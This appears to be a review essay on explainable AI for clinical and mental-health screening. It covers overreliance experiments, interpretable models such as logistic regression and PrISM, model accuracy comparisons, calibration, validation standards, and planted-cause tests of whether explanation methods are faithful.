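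Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph alone, without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 21 percentage points more often with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them from the AI's errors.

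That conclusion is plausible, but the accuracy figures cannot establish it, because an accuracy of 11.5% cannot fall by much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but she is scored as wrong either way. The share of physicians who adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been a better measure.

The finding that the least accurate people deferred most to the AI is hard to interpret for the same reason. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. With two such cases and no influence from the AI, a lay person who is right 80% of the time has a 4% chance of missing both, while one who is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance. At 11.5% accuracy, the chance is 78%. Less accurate people may well defer more, but they would have met this definition more often even if everybody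 had ignored the AI.

The physicians gained least from the written rationales, at 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, although this difference was not significant. Rationales did help them judge their own reliability. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they saw a rationale (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08).

### When the reasoning seems to help

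The best recent evidence for the value of written reasoning comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer.

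However, the instructions that produced different explanations also produced different diagnoses, so the groups did not receive equally good advice.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists matched a right diagnosis | Radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first diagnosis | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

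Spitzer and colleagues argue that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise its errors. The figures fit that claim when the reasoning is compared with the list of diagnoses, where radiologists usually adopted a wrong first diagnosis, but not when it is compared with the short answer. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists matched the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the short answer. These percentages rest on only a few cases, since GPT-4 got four of the 20 wrong with the reasoning and five with the short answer.

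Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of better advice. Radiologists were still more accurate with the reasoning in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But when the analysis included only cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the difference was no longer significant (94% accuracy with the reasoning and 90% with the short answer). With fewer cases, this analysis had less chance of detecting an effect. The reasoning itself may improve accuracy, but probably by less than the headline figure.

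The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning behind them was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). This did no harm in those cases, but it suggests that they often judged the diagnosis without checking the reasoning.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations led to severe overreliance in a simulated decision-support task whose participants included clinical experts. The explanations could help when people also saw a map of the image regions behind the prediction. Explanations were most useful when they were correct for correct advice and incorrect for incorrect advice. In mental health this match will often be missing, because a model can cite true and relevant symptoms and still give wrong advice.

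Other experiments found smaller effects. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports a tendency towards more overreliance with post-hoc explanations, but each group received only one incorrect prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. Only the first increase was significant.

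### Why people follow wrong advice

One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and may never examine the reasons it gives. The antidepressant experiment directly tested this idea with a placebo explanation, an empty statement about diagnosis codes. If the mere presence of an explanation made clinicians more likely to follow recommendations, the placebo would have raised accuracy when the recommendation was right and lowered it when it was wrong. Instead, accuracy was slightly lower with right recommendations and slightly higher with wrong ones, though neither difference was significant. The placebo does not seem to have made these clinicians more likely to follow the system.

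There is better evidence that fluent prose impresses lay people. Xu and colleagues had dermatologists rate the explanations in the skin-disease experiment. When the AI was right, lay people who saw poorly rated rationales benefited about 12 points more than those who saw poorly rated heat maps. The instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so other rationales might be less persuasive. The language model rarely invented signs of disease. When the AI wrongly predicted melanoma, the language model instead described real but ambiguous features of a harmless mole in terms of the criteria for melanoma, and someone without medical training had little chance of noticing.

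Another possibility is anchoring, in which people who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay too close to it. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's prediction before they made a diagnosis and others only afterwards. More people met the definition of deferential when the AI came first, and among physicians who saw rationales the share rose by 19 points. But the increase among lay people was not significant, and the order made no difference to final accuracy in either group. In the published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, Xu and colleagues write more cautiously that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

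Asking people to decide first does not guarantee that they will keep their initial judgement. Every physician in Ryan's experiment decided first, and two thirds of one group still changed their judgement. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people compared faces with AI advice that appeared immediately, on request or only when they disagreed with it. Delaying the advice did not significantly improve overall performance. People asked for it when they were unsure, and then followed it more often whether it was right or wrong. Delaying advice can also make it less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when given before the doctors formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

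Expertise should help if it gives people an independent answer to compare with the AI's. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, and the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This comparison is better evidence than the one with lay people, who had a much easier task.

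But clinicians can still follow wrong advice. Jabbour's participants worked in hospitals and diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help, yet biased predictions misled them. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment had an average of almost 14 years' experience, and most of them still adopted a wrong diagnosis when it was at the top of a list. Expertise probably protects people mainly when they already have good grounds for a different answer, so they are least able to check advice in the cases where they most want it.

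### From images to interviews

These results from skin photographs and X-rays may not fully carry over to psychological assessment, where diagnoses are harder to check. A biopsy can show whether a mole was melanoma, but there is no such test for depression, and even two clinicians who interview the same patient often disagree. A psychologist who accepts a model's incorrect flag may record a diagnosis that seems to confirm it, while one who rejects a correct flag may never see the patient again. Without reliable feedback, neither can easily learn when to trust the model.

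Faults in an explanation are also harder to see in mental health. If clinicians failed to benefit from a heat map that pointed outside the lungs, they seem even less likely to notice when an explanation lists a true and relevant symptom for the wrong reason.

Unlike Xu's physicians, who worked from a photograph, a psychologist can ask the patient questions. A good interview can reveal, without any explanation of the model's score, that a nurse is exhausted because of night shifts and a newborn. But the interview protects against a false flag only if the psychologist keeps an open mind. If she has just read that sleep and fatigue drove the score, she may spend more time on those symptoms and less on other possible causes. None of the experiments above measured how an explanation changes the questions a clinician asks.

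The advice was also more accurate in the experiment than in the earlier screening example. The AI was right about 83% of the photographs that lay people judged, but only 39% of the screening flags are right. If the gains and losses from the experiment applied to those flags, the prediction alone would lower accuracy by about 6 points, and a written rationale would lower it by about 8. These figures are not a forecast, because clinicians are not lay people judging moles and would probably become more sceptical after many false alarms. But an explanation that improved decisions when most of the advice was correct could make them worse in a clinic that shows explanations only for flagged patients, if most of the flags are wrong.

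Even then, following a false flag is not always a mistake. In Brown's survey, 87% of clinicians thought that missing a patient at high risk of suicide was worse than a false alarm, and 56% of those thought it at least five times worse. If a missed case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, acting on a flag is worthwhile when

$$\text{chance that the flag is right} > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

For *k* = 5 the threshold is about 17%, so a flag with a 39% chance of being right would justify an interview, though not medication. An experiment that counted every interview with a healthy person as overreliance would therefore misclassify justified interviews as errors.

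Accepting a low score for someone who is ill is a more dangerous kind of overreliance in screening. Some of the depressed people whom a screen misses will see a doctor who suspects depression, and a low score with sensible-sounding reasons could lead the doctor to dismiss that suspicion. Ryan's experiment gives some idea of the effect of a score alone, because the physicians saw the AI's advice without reasons. Among those who had judged the patient a good candidate for treatment or referral, 22% changed their minds when the AI recommended neither, compared with 5% when it agreed with them. The experiment leaves open whether an explanation would have made the physicians more cautious or easier to reassure.

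## Models that can be read without a separate explanation

A PHQ-9 total needs no separate explanation, and neither do some trained models, because their parameters or rules show how they produce each output. Researchers call these models inherently interpretable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards.

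### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, as many developers believe it must be, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or a questionnaire score. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict who will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

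Rudin also suggests that accurate, readable models may be common because, when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. The variety of models that makes SHAP values unstable would then also let developers choose one that people can read. This is a theory, so developers still have to check whether it holds for their own data.

She also argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. This is true of explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, but a narrower statement, such as "without low mood, this patient would not have been flagged", can be exactly right. Her argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that explanations leave things out.

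Rudin's practical objections are harder to answer. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. They could see it in a readable model. A doctor who knows that a newborn is keeping a patient awake could also see how many points the sleep item added, and discount them. Models that need more answers also give staff more chances to enter one wrongly. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

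Readable models can take a lot of work to build. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, looks for a short scoring system with whole-number points by solving

$$\min_{b_j \in \{-10,\dots,10\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\Bigr)+\lambda \times (\text{number of non-zero } b_j)$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is person *i*'s answer to item *j*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for people with the condition and −1 for others, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the number of points for item *j*. The first term penalises poor predictions, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every item the system uses. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adjusting a scoring system by hand before RiskSLIM helped him. The project produced a World Health Organization screening scale for ADHD in adults.

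Rudin's argument is harder to apply to text, speech and sensor recordings, which are not short lists of meaningful inputs. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death*, which used Swedish national registers, found very little difference between a penalised regression and more complex models. But it suggests that deep learning may have an advantage with clinical notes, recorded interviews and data from wearable devices.

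Rudin accepts that deep networks perform much better on images. She describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with stored examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. A screening model might likewise compare a patient's sentences with typical sentences from training interviews. But a network would still have to learn which sentences count as similar, and that part would be hard to read.

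### A definition for mental health

Joyce and colleagues define an understandable model as one that is both transparent and interpretable. Transparency concerns the inputs and any quantities that the model derives from them. These must correspond closely to how people understand the same information, or have clinically meaningful relationships to each other. Interpretability concerns the calculation that follows, and requires at least one of three things:

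- Function: someone can describe how the calculation turns inputs into outputs.
- Structure: the model's parameters have a clinical meaning.
- Presentation: a person can explore how the output changes with the inputs.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, meets all three conditions. With low mood and poor sleep as inputs, such a model might be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.20 + 1.35 \times \text{low mood} + 0.81 \times \text{poor sleep}$$

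where *p* is the risk of depression and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. A person with neither symptom has odds of 0.11, which is a risk of 10%. Low mood multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>1.35</sup>, or 3.86, and poor sleep multiplies them by 2.25. These multipliers are called odds ratios. They are easy to misread, since low mood multiplies the odds by 3.86 but only triples the risk, from 10% to 30%. Someone with both symptoms has odds of 0.96, a risk of 49%. Joyce and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find frequencies easier, as in "49 of 100 people with these symptoms".

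The earlier invented model gave the same risks as the regression to people with one symptom or none, but 60% to the patient with both. With a 50% cutoff, the regression would therefore miss a patient whom that model flags. A developer could fix this by adding a term that multiplies the odds by 1.56 when both symptoms are present, and the model would still be easy to read. But 20 inputs have 190 possible pairs, and nobody could follow a model with a term for each. More flexible models can find such interactions without a developer specifying them, so the accuracy lost by choosing a simple model depends largely on how much interactions matter.

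Joyce and colleagues' definition is more permissive than Rudin's position. A neural network with familiar inputs could meet it if clinicians could move sliders and watch the predicted risk change, though Rudin would presumably still call the network a black box. Sliders can correctly show, for example, whether better sleep would lower one patient's score, but not what the network does with every combination of answers.

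### How PrISM turns answers into probabilities

PrISM, the model whose uncertainty plots the Danish psychologists liked, is a larger readable model. Kelly, Jensen and colleagues describe its design in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*. It has 91 inputs, most of which are answers to questionnaires about depression, anxiety, panic, social anxiety and fears. The others include previous diagnoses, source of income and the treatment the patient applied for.

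PrISM first combines the answers to each questionnaire into a score:

$$s_q = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_{i \in q} w_i x_i\Bigr)$$

An ordinary total weights every answer equally, whereas PrISM learns the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* from past patients. In the PHQ-9, loss of interest and low mood received the largest weights. In the seven-item anxiety questionnaire, trouble relaxing and uncontrollable worry received almost all the weight.

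PrISM then calculates a weighted sum *z<sub>c</sub>* of these scores and the background facts for each of the clinic's four treatments, and converts the four sums into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

The spread in the uncertainty plots comes from repeating this calculation with some of the weights switched off.

One test patient scored 15 on the PHQ-9, which indicates moderately severe depression, and 13 on the panic questionnaire. PrISM gave panic disorder the highest probability, in agreement with the psychologists, but its estimates for panic and depression overlapped. The panic score contributed most to the panic prediction, and the PHQ-9 score most to the depression prediction. PrISM calculates these contributions by multiplying each score by its weight. This amounts to comparing the patient with someone who scores zero, so a readable model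 also has a reference case.

PrISM's four probabilities always add up to 100%, so it cannot indicate that someone needs no treatment. Every patient in its data had received one of the four treatments. A clinician or someone else has to decide separately whether a person needs treatment at all, which is usually the purpose of screening.

PrISM's first choice matched the psychologists' for 207 (78%) of the 267 patients reserved for testing. It identified 88% of the patients with specific phobia but only 70% of those with social phobia. When it misclassified patients with social phobia, it most often chose depression. Kelly and colleagues compared two ways of keeping the weights small and found similar accuracy. They did not compare PrISM with a less readable model, so the results do not show whether its readable design made it less accurate. They also did not compare it with a simple rule,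 such as choosing the disorder with the most severe questionnaire score.

### Accuracy on questionnaires and records

Other researchers have compared simple and complex models on the same patients. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, used data from 25.8 million visits by about 3.1 million people in seven American health systems. They compared a logistic regression with 100 predictors to random forests, neural networks and combinations of models that drew on about 1,500 predictors. *Investigating the role of mental health and lifestyle behaviours* predicted suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts among adolescents. *Exploration of comorbidity mechanisms between chronic pain and depression* identified depression in a Chinese cohort. In the table, the complex model is a combination of three models in the two rows on visits and boosted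 decision trees in the other rows.

| Prediction | Measure | Logistic regression | Complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt within 90 days of a mental health specialty visit | AUC | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Suicide attempt within 90 days of a general medical visit | AUC | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Suicidal thoughts in adolescents | AUC | 0.869 | 0.872 |
| Suicide plans in adolescents | AUC | 0.850 | 0.855 |
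| Suicide attempts in adolescents | AUC | 0.806 | 0.820 |
| Depression in the Chinese cohort | Accuracy | 71.8% | 71.3% |

These differences are small, but they can matter when a health system screens millions of visits. When Shortreed and colleagues flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of specialty visits, the regression caught 16.0% of the visits that preceded a suicide attempt and the combined model caught 18.2%, or about 660 more of the 29,910 such visits in their validation data. The regression also overestimated the risk in its top group, predicting 14.9% on average when the actual rate was 10.4%. The combined model was closer, predicting 12.3% when the actual rate was 11.1%.

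A regression with 100 predictors is not especially easy to read, and Shortreed and colleagues acknowledge that even logistic regression becomes complex as predictors are added. Their study is good evidence that a simple method can perform almost as well as a complex one, but weaker evidence that a scoring system short enough to read at a glance can do the same.

A smaller study had a similar result. *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested models for detecting depressive symptoms in people with a lung disease, and none of the complex models was meaningfully better than logistic regression.

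There are exceptions. *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients* found that combinations of models outperformed traditional methods on the records of 32,661 patients, with a best F1 of 0.68. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, a transformer improved the AUC by 9.0% over a combination of other models. This suggests that some complex models can extract more information from records than others, although this comparison was not against a readable model.

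Pooled results are harder to use because the models come from different studies, so differences in performance may reflect the patients as much as the methods. For example, *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports that boosted trees had the highest AUC for suicide attempts, while decision trees, which can be readable if they are small, had the highest sensitivity and specificity for suicidal thoughts.

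With questionnaires and coded records, a simple model is usually only slightly less accurate than a complex one, and sometimes no less accurate. Simple models probably work well with questionnaires because the designers have already turned a person's experience into a few meaningful items that work well when added together.

### Accuracy on text and speech

With an interview, the developer or the model has to do that work. Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026), in *A transparent four-feature speech model for depression screening*, trained a logistic regression on transcripts from DAIC-WOZ. They removed the interviewer's words, so the model could not use the shortcut in Ellie's prompts. It has four inputs:

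| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of words on a list of negative words, such as "hopeless" | 0.458 |
| One number derived from a language model | 0.295 |
| Overall negative sentiment | 0.275 |
| Average distance between grammatically linked words | −0.124 |

The AUC was 0.760 on 47 test interviews. Mekulu and colleagues chose a low cut-off to avoid missing cases, which gave a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 57%. If 10% of the people screened were depressed, about 19% of those flagged would actually be depressed, compared with 39% in the earlier example.

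The number from the language model is hard to understand, even though its weight is easy to read. A small transformer turns each transcript into 384 numbers, and the software reduces these to one. Mekulu and colleagues read the transcripts with the highest and lowest values to find out what that number measures. One person with a high value talked about racism and police brutality, and another about being nervous. People with low values talked about New York or hiking. They suggest that the number reflects psychological tension, but concede that this is speculative. It might instead reflect the topic, in which case people who mention discrimination would tend to get higher risk scores.

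Joyce and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for complicated data, in which a complex component produces a few measurements and a readable model combines them. This works better if the measurements have a clear meaning. In the study of veterans, software extracted patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Adding this information to the coded data improved the AUC by 1.7% for the combined model and 1.8% for the transformer. A logistic regression could use the same kind of information, although someone would have to check that the software had extracted it correctly.

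Mekulu and colleagues write that their model outperforms many more complex ones, but they did not test a complex model on the same interviews. Smrke and Klén conclude from this paper and others that transparency and performance can coexist. Each of the 47 interviews accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy, so even a direct comparison could not have detected differences as small as those in the medical records.

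Readable models may lose more accuracy on language than on questionnaires. A count of negative words treats "I no longer feel hopeless" much like "I feel hopeless", while a language model can use the whole sentence. Converting a complex pattern into readable terms can also lose information. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from transformers trained on tables of medical and population data. For heart disease, the AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.717 when they translated the rules into ordinary measurements. In the other five datasets, translation lost almost nothing or improved the result. None of the datasets concerned mental health, so the loss for psychological interviews remains unknown.

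Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would let developers sell a black box if they report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems better suited to text and speech, because it would produce the missing comparisons between black boxes and readable models without assuming their result.

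### What the weights leave open

A readable model can still learn from bad labels. If a developer uses the nine PHQ-9 items to predict the PHQ-9 total, the prediction is circular because the total is the sum of those items. Logistic regression makes the circularity easy to see but doesn't remove it. PrISM learned from the psychologists' treatment choices, so its weights describe how to reproduce those choices, including any mistakes.

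Correlated items also make weights hard to interpret. A weight shows how the output changes when one input changes and all the others stay the same. If low mood and loss of interest nearly always occur together, few patients provide evidence of their separate effects, so small changes in the data can shift weight from one item to the other.

This happened to some extent in PrISM. Its training method pushes the weights of redundant inputs to zero, which shortens the list of factors a clinician has to read. When Kelly and colleagues trained the model 30 times, the PHQ-9 score had the largest positive weight for depression in 21 runs, and a previous diagnosis of depression had the largest in the other nine. In the version they describe, the total for the fear questionnaire used only the questions about agoraphobia, probably because the other fears overlapped with them. A clinician would be wrong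 to conclude from this omission that the other fears do not matter.

People can also mistake readable weights for causal effects. The strongest negative weight for panic disorder was for using euphoric drugs. Patients who used these drugs may simply have been more likely to receive one of the other three treatments, so the weight does not mean that the drugs protect people from panic.

Seeing how a model works can also lead people to rely on it too much. In their interview study, Kelly and colleagues cite research that found this risk when explanations did not make a system's limits clear.

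## What validation would be needed

Knowing how a model produced a score is not enough to decide whether to rely on it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency or protection against bias that people expect from them, at least for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to achieve those goals and caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing models and monitoring them for flaws, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks.

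One of their reasons, as McCradden and colleagues summarise it, is that nobody can reliably compute whether an explanation is specific to the patient or reflects how the model works in general. This seems too strong for SHAP on questionnaire answers, because SHAP starts from the patient's own answers and usually gives different values when they change. The criticism is fairer for a highlighted area on an X-ray, where the viewer has to guess what the model recognised.

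Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, base their reply on that difference, since an entry in a health record has a meaning that a single pixel lacks. If an explanation highlights a patient's weight and blood sugar, a clinician can consider whether they make the prediction sensible. She may also notice that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, because developers should evaluate every model thoroughly whether or not it comes with explanations. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often recruit unrepresentative patients, so explanations could save effort by exposing implausible models before a trial begins.

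Validation doesn't establish whether a particular person is depressed. If 39% of flagged people are depressed, the clinician still has to find out whether her patient is one of them. An explanation may not help her do this, since she could ask the same questions without one. Researchers can test whether explanations help with individual cases, instead of assuming that they do or don't.

The amount of evidence needed depends on what happens after a person is flagged. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the ethical literature, reports the argument that more far-reaching decisions need more justification, so compulsory admission to hospital would need the most.

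Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, list several properties that people run together, including accurate prediction, faithful explanation, the user's understanding and benefit to patients. Evidence for one is a reason to test the others, not a substitute for testing them. That suggests four tests, which get slower and more expensive from top to bottom:

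| What to test | Question | Comparison | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Does a high score mean that this person probably has the condition? | Scores and a sound criterion, in new patients | Do not use the model |
| The explanation | Does it describe what the model computed? | The explanation and causes that the tester planted or changed | Do not show the explanation |
| The reader | Do people decide better when they see it? | The same predictions with and without it | Show the score alone |
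| The service | Are patients better off? | Care with and without the system | Do not introduce the system, or change what follows a flag |

### Testing the score

External validation means testing the finished model, with its cut-off fixed, on people from places and periods not used to develop it. For a depression screen, interviewers who do not know the scores should assess these people, and they must include some whom the model did not flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a clinic that interviewed only the 220 flagged patients would find 85 cases and miss the other 15. Interviewing a random fifth of the unflagged group, 156 people, would find about three of those 15. Three cases would be enough to show that the screen misses people, but too few to estimate precisely how many.

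Validation samples need to be large. To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 196 people with depression. If 10% of patients have depression, researchers have to interview about 1,960 to find that many. They need roughly the same number again for each group for which they want an equally precise estimate, such as older men or people interviewed in a second language. The study of the four-feature speech model used 47 test interviews, which is far too few for this.

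A model's probabilities should also match reality. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk have the condition. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bands and averages the gap in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed rate}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of predictions in band *b*, and *n* is the total.

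A number that looks like a probability may not be one. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. For a note about a man with chest pressure and very low blood pressure, one model gave "immediate" care a probability of 0.896 and reported a "confidence" of 0.632. The second number only measures how concentrated the probabilities are, so it does not mean the model has a 63% chance of being right.

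The probabilities could be misleading too. On sentences designed to cause errors in models that rely on overlapping words, the smallest model gave its answers an average probability of 0.876 but got only 66% of them right. A standard correction lowered these probabilities and cut the calibration error from 0.213 to 0.042. It doesn't change which answer is most probable, so the model still got a third of the cases wrong.

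Poor calibration often comes from a change in the base rate. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset in which half the people are depressed, and a clinic uses it where 10% are. If nothing else differs, the clinic should adjust the odds:

$$\text{odds in the clinic} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{0.10/0.90}{0.50/0.50}$$

A risk of 0.60 means odds of 1.5. The adjustment reduces those odds to 0.17, a risk of about 14%. It doesn't change anyone's rank, so the AUC would not reveal the error. A SHAP chart would still correctly divide the 0.60 among the model's inputs.

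Psychologists have their own rules for this kind of evidence, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American organisations publish them: the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The 2014 edition describes five kinds of evidence for validity. For a screening classifier, they would be roughly as follows:

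- Content: the inputs cover the condition. A depression model with no question about low mood or loss of interest has an obvious gap.
- Response processes: people understand the questions as the designers intended, and the scoring uses their answers for the intended reasons.
- Internal structure: the inputs relate to each other as theory predicts, and do so in every group.
- Relations to other variables: scores agree with diagnostic interviews and do not rise merely because someone is physically ill or works nights.
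- Consequences: using the scores brings the expected benefits without unexpected harm.

External validation mainly shows how a model's scores relate to other variables. Some models trained on DAIC-WOZ relied on the interviewer's follow-up questions, and such a model could predict well in any clinic that used the same script. Evidence about response processes would count against it, because its scoring would use the interviewer's words when it should use the patient's. A post-hoc explanation could provide this evidence, since it is supposed to show what the scoring uses, but only if someone has first checked that it describes the model.

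A hospital should check a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards, because patients, record-keeping and treatment change. It can start by running the model silently, recording predictions without showing them to staff. Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this with a model of suicide risk. According to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, developers trained the model on the records of 3,250 people who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not, and from 2019 it silently calculated a score at the start of routine visits. About 20% of the people in the training data had attempted suicide, a far higher share than among ordinary patients, so the model's predicted probabilities particularly needed checking.

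### Planting a known cause

An explanation is harder to test than a score because there is usually no independent record of what caused the model's output. One solution is to create a case where the tester knows the cause.

Delaunay did this in two ways. A program generated 300 emergency-department notes from templates. Each note contained one or two sentences with a real clinical flag, such as continuous seizures or a blood pressure of 68/40, along with neutral sentences about the patient's life. A third of the notes also contained a distractor, an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, such as one about a very worried family. The program recorded each sentence's position, so Delaunay could measure whether an explanation pointed to the flags or to the distractor.

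For the smallest model, 48% to 56% of the words the explanation methods ranked highest came from the flags, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. In notes with a distractor, 12% to 19% of the top words came from the distractor, compared with about 25% for a random ranking. The methods included LIME, two versions of SHAP, and deleting one word at a time.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the explanations were faithful. Delaunay knew which words ought to matter to a doctor but did not know which ones the model relied on. A program that highlighted every word in a medical dictionary would also find the flags, without running the model. And if a model did react to the worried family, a faithful explanation would highlight the family and score badly. Delaunay counted only cases that the model classified correctly, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since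 a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Finding the flag is therefore a test of plausibility, with a computer program judging in place of the clinician.

The other experiment avoided this problem by using causes that have no medical meaning. Delaunay instructed the models to classify a routine note as urgent if it contained a code word such as "velvet". Removing a single code word typically lowered the probability of "urgent" from about 0.98 to under 0.01, which showed that the word had caused the answer. The smallest model followed only 34% of these rules, and the others followed 88% to 97%. Delaunay scored the explanations only where the model followed the rule. The table shows the share of code words that each method ranked at the top.

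| Rule for "urgent" | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two code words | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three code words | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two code words | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Deleting one word at a time is a poor way to find which words matter to a model's prediction when several are each enough to produce it, because the remaining words keep the predicted probability high. Psychological questionnaires have the same kind of redundancy. If low mood and loss of interest could each trigger a flag and a person reported both, deleting either answer would leave the flag in place, and an explanation based on single deletions could suggest that neither mattered.

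Each row is based on 22 to 28 cases, and a code word is unusually easy to find. A depression classifier probably combines many weak, correlated signals, so a method that finds "velvet" may still misdescribe the classifier. The notes were also artificial and had nothing to do with mental health. A more realistic test would plant a shortcut in a real screening dataset, much as Adebayo and colleagues planted artefacts such as blurred backgrounds. For example, the tester could add a harmless phrase to most transcripts from depressed people before training the classifier. Nobody should rely on a method that misses this phrase to show that a model is free of shortcuts.

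### Removing inputs and scrambling the model

Removal tests do not require a planted cause. The tester removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. A common measure, comprehensiveness, averages this fall over several amounts of removal:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\bigl(p(\text{full case}) - p(\text{case without its top } k)\bigr)$$

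*K* is the set of amounts, for example the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For the invented patient with a risk of 0.60, removing low mood lowers the risk by 0.40 and removing poor sleep lowers it by 0.30. An explanation that ranks low mood first therefore does better when the tester removes one input. A companion measure, sufficiency, is how much of the score remains when the tester keeps only the top inputs.

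On the emergency notes, removing the top words lowered the probability of the smallest model's answer by 0.43 to 0.46 on average, while removing random words lowered it by only 0.06. So the explanations did identify words that affected the model's answer. The method that deletes one word at a time had been the best at finding the clinical flags, which made up 55% of its top words, compared with 48% for Kernel SHAP. But it did slightly worse than the other methods in the removal test. Someone choosing a method by how well it finds what a doctor would look for would have picked the one that described the model least well.

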